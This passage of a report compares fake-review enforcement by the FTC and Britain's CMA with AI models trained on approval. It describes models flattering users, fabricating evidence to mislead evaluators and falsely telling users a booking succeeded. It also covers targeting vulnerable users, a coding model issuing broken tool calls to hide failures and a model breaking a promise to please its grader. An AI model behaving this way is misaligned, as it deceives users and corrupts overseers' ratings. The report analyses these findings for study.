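The companies had five business days to name a person responsible for compliance and describe how they would avoid further violations. The FTC also advised them to delete the offending reviews from their own sites and try to get them removed elsewhere. Near Media points out that the letters make penalties easier to win later, because a company that received one can hardly claim it did not know about the rule.

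Near Media also says that the letters told companies to end "gatekeeping", and it lists review gating among the practices the rule specifically prohibits. But Section 465.4 does not cover gating, and none of the ten accusations Near Media lists is about screening out unhappy customers.

The letters probably had little effect on anyone who did not receive one. Near Media argues that review abuse will continue if the only consequence is having to submit a plan. Secrecy further weakened the deterrent because the recipients, unlike the businesses that Yelp catches, faced no publicity until a trade publication asked for their names.

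### The order against Rytr

On the same day, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, a company that sells AI writing tools. The FTC had accused Rytr in 2024 of selling a tool that could turn a few words from a user into a customer review with details the user had never supplied. Rytr settled, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. DLA Piper (2025) describes the FTC's decision to reopen the case on its own initiative as exceptionally rare.

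The FTC said it made the decision because it now thought that the original complaint had not met the legal requirements of the FTC Act and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The case had rested on Section 5 of the Act, so the decision did not change the rule.

The two actions of December 22 are compatible. A law firm that posts praise from people who were never clients deceives readers, while some customers of a writing tool may use it honestly, for instance to turn rough notes about a real meal into readable sentences. The rule prohibits writing, creating, selling and buying fake reviews but does not mention supplying software that can write them. If the FTC leaves toolmakers alone, it must pursue what may be thousands of users one at a time.

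### The cases that followed

In its 2026 cases over misleading reviews, the FTC sometimes invoked the rule and sometimes relied on other laws.

| Announced | Company | Alleged conduct involving reviews | Did the FTC invoke the reviews rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | TruHeight, supplements | Reviews by staff, rewards for five stars, bots | Yes |
| May 2026 | Premium Home Service, home repairs | Fake reviews of invented local businesses | Yes, with civil penalties sought |
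| October 2026 | Digital Forensics, help for blackmail victims | Paid testimonials, pressure to remove complaints | Not reported |
| October 2026 | GovAssist, passport services | Fake praise on Trustpilot and other sites | No |
| November 2026 | Shein, fashion | Suppression of negative reviews | Not reported |

TruHeight sold supplements that it claimed would make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC, employees wrote several thousand five-star reviews on its website that appeared to come from customers. The FTC says these reviews stayed up until at least November 2024, a few weeks after the rule took effect. The agency also says the company gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews and used bots posing as real people to comment on its Facebook and Instagram pages.

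The settlement set a judgment of $4 million but suspended part of it because TruHeight and its owners could not pay the full amount. They had to pay $750,000, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment*, a report on the final order. If there were 3,000 staff-written reviews, that is $250 per review, less than half a percent of the maximum penalty. The payment also settled the charges over the health claims. TruHeight could owe up to $53,088 for each future violation of the order.

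The Department of Justice, suing on the FTC's behalf, accuses the Chicago company Premium Home Service of posing as thousands of local repair businesses. It says the company created over 15,000 fake profiles on Google Search and Maps and copied photos of people from unrelated companies' staff directories. Real customers left one-star reviews, and the FTC alleges that the company posted invented five-star reviews to dilute them.

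To keep an average of 4.5 stars after a one-star review, a business needs seven fake five-star reviews, because the one-star review is 3.5 stars below the average and each fake is only half a star above it. At the maximum penalty, seven fakes could cost about $372,000. The lawsuit seeks civil penalties, but it also alleges false statements used to obtain customers' financial information, so a penalty might not be for the reviews alone.

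Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, took this case as a sign that the FTC was stepping up its enforcement of the rule. DLA Piper had seen the warning letters as evidence that the agency would look specifically for review violations, not just act on those it found during other investigations. The two lawsuits don't fully support this. TruHeight allegedly made false health claims to parents, and Premium Home Service allegedly took money for technicians who often never came. The FTC might well have sued both without the fake reviews. A restaurant that serves real food and buys 18 fake reviews is a much less attractive target, and there is no example of a penalty against a seller like that in the rule's first two years.

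The October suits also concern larger alleged frauds. Digital Forensics, an Ohio company, offered to stop criminals who were threatening to publish victims' intimate photos. Smalley (2026) reports in the news site The Record that the FTC accused the company of collecting at least $60 million for help it did not provide. The company allegedly paid Uber drivers to post made-up testimonials with staged photos, and told some dissatisfied customers they would get a partial refund only if they removed their negative reviews. A federal court has temporarily halted its business.

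Smalley does not say whether the FTC invoked the rule. The testimonials resemble what section 465.2 prohibits, and the scheme allegedly ran until July 2026, long after the rule took effect. The rule less clearly covers the refund condition, because section 465.4 concerns rewards for writing reviews, not for removing them, and withholding a refund is not obviously one of the threats listed in section 465.7. This gap is significant because removing bad reviews can raise an average rating considerably, though Section 5 may fill it.

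The FTC's suit against GovAssist and a related company did not rely on the rule, even though the FTC (2026) put fake reviews in the title of its announcement. The companies allegedly used Google ads to pose as the US government and took more than $40 million from over 300,000 people who needed passports or similar documents. *Lawsuit Filed Against Two Companies for Alleged Passport Service Scams* (Diaz, 2026) lists the laws the FTC cited: the FTC Act, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which protects financial information, and a separate rule against impersonating the government. The FTC may have seen little need for the reviews rule, since breaking the impersonation rule can also lead to refunds and civil penalties.

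Shein's settlement came a month later. D'Innocenzio reports that the $100 million will compensate consumers, so it is not a civil penalty. The report does not mention the rule. The FTC alleged that Shein put low-rated reviews through extra screening, which closely matches the conduct addressed by section 465.7, which requires a business to apply the same criteria to every review. The rule covers reviews that a business does not display, so it would be harder to apply to reviews that Shein only delayed.

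### The British ban

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 goes further than the US rule by requiring businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The act has also banned fake reviews themselves since April 6, 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's consumer and competition regulator, can fine violators up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover without first going to court.

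The British ban also covers some conduct that the US rule does not. It prohibits reviews that conceal an incentive, even if the reward did not depend on praise, so it would apply to a scheme like AmeriFreight's. It also treats removing negative reviews while publishing positive ones as misleading in itself, whereas the FTC must show that the business falsely presented its reviews as complete.

The first large concessions came from investigations the CMA had opened in 2021 under older law. In January 2025, Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using fake reviews and to switch off new reviews for repeat offenders. In June, Amazon promised to strengthen its systems for detecting fakes and to penalize sellers who use them. It also agreed to act against sellers who move reviews from a successful product to a different one, a practice the FTC had dropped from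 the list of those its rule would ban. By then the CMA was checking other review platforms to see which needed to do more to comply with the new ban.

A duty on platforms avoids one of the main weaknesses of the American approach, which is that the FTC has to find and sue sellers individually, including those based abroad. Amazon can delete a seller's reviews or lower its products in search results wherever the seller is, and the threat of a fine gives it a stronger incentive to do so. It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable, because stricter removal catches more fakes but also deletes more reviews from honest customers.

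## AI models trained on human approval

The American and British rules on reviews apply to businesses that mislead their customers, but an AI model can learn to raise its ratings without anyone choosing to mislead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these ratings. Training then rewards the main model for the predicted ratings of its answers instead of their actual quality, so it becomes more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings.

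A reward model usually gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)).

If A scores one point higher than B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The formula is the same whether they prefer A because it is correct or because it is confident, long or flattering.

Training on human approval can make a model more agreeable even if the model has no intention to please. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers half the time and frank ones the other half, and raters approve of 60 percent of the agreeable answers and 50 percent of the frank ones. If each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its approval rate, the odds of an agreeable answer grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After ten rounds, 86 percent of the answers are agreeable.

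Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of ways that models earn reward without doing what their developers wanted, reports that reward models learn to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views. It adds that larger models can be more sycophantic than smaller ones because they are better at working out what a user believes.

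Some researchers connect these problems to Goodhart's law, and others to recommender systems, which choose posts or videos by how people react to them. The comparisons with sellers' tactics below are this report's own.

### Wrong answers that look right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. They used tasks with known correct answers, so they could measure correctness as well as approval.

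In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

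The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare AI models. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly tried simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
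|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0 percent before, 65.1 after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7 percent before, 70.2 after |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6 percent before, 47.9 after |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the first reading reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5 percent of the answers after RLHF, a higher error rate than random guessing would produce.

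After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the few tests evaluators tried. Evaluators spent slightly longer on this code than on programs written before RLHF, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. However, the models were small, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

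The sellers described earlier mostly left the product unchanged and changed who rated it or when, so none of their tactics is a close match. The nearest equivalent would be a vacuum cleaner built to impress on its first day and break after the buyer has posted a review. The studies of Amazon did not examine whether sellers did this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the previous version three days later because the update was too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

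The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward used in training, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a reward based on thumbs ratings can encourage flattery even when the main reward penalizes it. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the thumbs ratings add two. If the thumbs ratings count for 10 percent of the total, flattery lowers the model's total reward by 0.7 points (0.9 × −1 + 0.1 × 2). If they count for 40 percent, flattery raises it by 0.2. Flattery increases the total reward once the thumbs ratings count for more than one third.

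OpenAI had evidence against the update before releasing it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. But a small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions, which it later called "the wrong call". The trials measured much the same kind of approval that OpenAI had used in training, so they could miss sycophancy, just as a star rating doesn't show whether the reviews behind it are fake.

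The case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. It described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for a version without the thumbs ratings.

Of sellers' tactics, giving reviewers free products is the closest to flattery by an AI model. Both please the rater regardless of how good the product is. The comparison is only partial, because ChatGPT flattered users whether or not they rated the answer, and many may not have recognized it as flattery.

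OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Early ratings posed a similar problem for Amazon shoppers, because one-star reviews became more common after the paid positive reviews stopped.

### Goodbyes that earn hearts

Meta has published a controlled test of training on users' reactions, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages from the company's chatbot, Meta AI, would get a heart emoji from users. They then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

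They made three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much the hearts counted, and assigned users to them at random. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7 percent | +28 percent |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4 percent | −16 percent |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72 percent | 2.0 percent | 2.8 percent |

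Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye. It answered one greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day, and it repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

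App developers use a similar tactic when they ask for a rating just after a win, when users tend to be generous. Meta's chatbot did not control when users could react, but it learned to produce words that go with such a moment. It said goodbye prematurely, which does not make a conversation any better.

The goodbyes probably account for only a small part of the extra hearts. About one message in a thousand got a heart before the change, so a 28 percent increase is 280 more hearts per million messages. The heavily trained version said "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million. If each of these was twice as likely as usual to get a heart, they added about 21 of the 280. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Some users may have preferred this tone, so part of the increase may reflect a real improvement for them.

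Hearts did carry some information about satisfaction. People who gave hearts on their first day were more likely to use Meta AI in their second week, although this correlation doesn't show that more hearts would make people return. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, so that the model isn't rewarded for saying goodbye unless the user wants to leave.

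Meta was more cautious with users' reactions in another project. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward and relied mostly on comparisons by trained annotators. They kept only two of the user signals they tried, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples.

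The project still aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much. In week-long trials, seven of the eight models released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4 percent on the measure of depth. Rewarding continued conversation avoids the incentive to say goodbye, but it could also reward a model for prolonging conversations by never fully answering people.

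*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behavior, at several points in time, instead of a single positive reaction. Developers can then see which behavior a model is exploiting and penalize it. For example, if a model gets heart reactions by saying goodbye, developers might detect the problem by measuring whether users got what they came for.

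### Different answers for different raters

A model can also learn to treat people differently if its input contains signs of who is rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used simulated users because training a model to mislead real people would be costly and might be unethical. Other AI models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on those ratings over several rounds.

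In one of the study's four settings, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while still giving the other users appropriate answers.

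A model can learn to harm the group even though it is small. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit gains one point from each of 2 users and loses one from each of the other 98. Encouraging everyone would lose a net 96 points, so a model that couldn't tell users apart would learn not to. A model that can tell them apart gains 2 points by encouraging only the 2. Its average behavior hardly changes, which may explain why standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the problem.

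Amazon sellers did something similar when they sent free products to people who had left generous reviews before. But the sellers chose their raters and gave them all the same product, while the chatbot had to serve everyone and varied its responses. Review gating is also partly similar, because the business treats customers differently depending on the rating it expects from them.

Another setting is closer to the seller's tactic of collecting ratings before goods arrive, as Sitejabber's survey did. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they could not see. They gave bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. They rated it before they could discover that they had no booking.

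Williams and colleagues used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. Sellers also adapt to filters. Those who recruited reviewers on Facebook gave them search terms instead of a link to avoid detection by Amazon's software.

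The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment cannot show how many real people reward harmful answers. It does show that ordinary training can teach a model to find and exploit such people if they exist and the model can recognize them.

### Failures that don't count

Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, found two similar problems while training its coding model, Composer, on real users' work. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor turns users' interactions with Composer into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours.

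Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. At first, Cursor discarded training examples that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score.

Suppose a success earns one point and a failure loses one. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task loses 0.4 points on average by trying (0.3 − 0.7). If a broken call counts as zero, the model scores higher on average by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures, which makes an honest attempt at least as good as a broken call on every task.

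The second problem arose because part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. AI Beat (2026), a blog, reports that the questions became more frequent and the number of edits dropped sharply. A programmer may welcome one good question before a risky change, but still needs the model to make the edit.

Both problems resemble review gating and review suppression because they keep likely failures out of the average. A dentist who sends the Google link only to happy patients also gets a higher rating without giving better care. The broken calls are the closer match because they removed bad results from the record. By asking questions, Composer avoided work that might have earned a bad result, which is more like a restaurant turning away difficult customers. Unlike Google, Cursor could see the whole record,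 so it could find and close the gap.

### Siding with the grader

A model could get high ratings because it does what its developers want, or because it has learned to do whatever earns a high score. Its behavior looks the same in both cases as long as the score rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two cases by changing what a model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

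The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and similar documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

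Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent | 78 points |

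The late version had broken the promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so their main effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only that result might conclude that the model valued honesty for its own sake.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more often when these conflicted with the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, so they had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

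The researchers also examined a different OpenAI model, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks where it could earn reward by altering the tests. Swapping the grader's preference on one style choice shifted this model's behavior by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning one way to cheat seems to have made the model generally more responsive to its grader.

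These results concern automated graders, so they are only indirect evidence about human approval. The o3 versions came from a single run and had not gone through safety training, and most of the tasks were short. The method also depends on whether a model treats the invented documents as true and retains their content.

No seller's tactic matches this finding, because it is about what a model responds to, not a particular way of raising a score. To run the same test on restaurant owners, a researcher would have to convince some of them that Yelp had started rewarding slow service, then check whether they served customers more slowly.

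### AI companies on a public voting site

AI companies can also behave like sellers. Chatbot Arena, the site whose votes Wen and colleagues used, shows people answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests. A high ranking is good publicity for a company, much as an extra star is for a seller.

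*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million of these contests and found that companies could test several versions of a model on the site under false names and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs in that period.

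Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good, because some get luckier votes than others. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are 95 percent margins, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

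Real differences between versions add to the gain. Two versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, although elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for twenty versions.

The site's operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They estimated that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes come in. They also said the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

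Arena, as the site is now called, is right that new votes gradually remove the effect of luck. If a model's score is 20 points too high at release, as many new votes as it had then will cut the error to about 10. Honest reviews dilute fake ones in the same way. But a model's ranking may attract the most attention in its first days, before enough new votes come in. The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism either. Everyone agrees that the two copies were equally good, but a company could have published only the luckier score.

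The operators also argued that helping companies find their best version is useful. This is a good defense of the part of the gain that reflects real differences between versions. A restaurant that tries ten soups and serves the most popular one has improved its menu. But the ranking is unfair if one company tests 27 versions and its competitor tests only one, because it compares the first company's best attempt with the other's typical one.

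Arena denied favoring large companies. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also noted it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, the AI company where several of the paper's authors work. Singh and colleagues disclose that they have submitted models to the site and that this experience led to the study.

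Selective publication of Arena scores resembles relaunching a poorly reviewed product as a new item with no reviews. In both cases, the public sees the latest attempt without the record of earlier ones. Selective publication also resembles hiding bad reviews, but less closely, because a company that hides a low Arena score also withdraws the version that earned it.

A score can also be attached to the wrong product. Meta's Maverick model, part of the Llama 4 family, rose to second place in April 2025, but users who tried it were less impressed. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article, cites a report that Meta may have used a slightly different version on the site, "optimized for conversationality". This resembles moving a popular phone charger's reviews to a blender, the practice that the FTC left out of its rule, although two versions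 of Maverick have much more in common than a charger and a blender.

The operators said in an earlier reply, quoted by the blogger Willison, that they published scores only for released models. That rule is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch, but a company can still test many versions and release the one with the best score.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena instead promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received 2,000 votes after its release. The label would warn readers that luck may have raised the score, but they still would not see the scores of the rejected versions.

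### How models differ from sellers

A model can learn to mislead raters without intending to, unlike a seller who knowingly buys fake reviews, so the threat of a fine or a public warning does not deter it in the same way. Each attempt is also far cheaper than the $19.40 fake Amazon review in the earlier example. Meta's training on hearts generated roughly five million answers in one or two days on 256 specialized chips. If each chip cost $2 an hour, that is less than half a cent per answer, so training can find tricks that no seller could afford to look for. Amazon and Yelp also have to police sellers they don't control, while an AI developer usually controls both the model and the ratings used to train it. The developer can correct the ratings or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did within days, but it also profits when users like what the model tells them.
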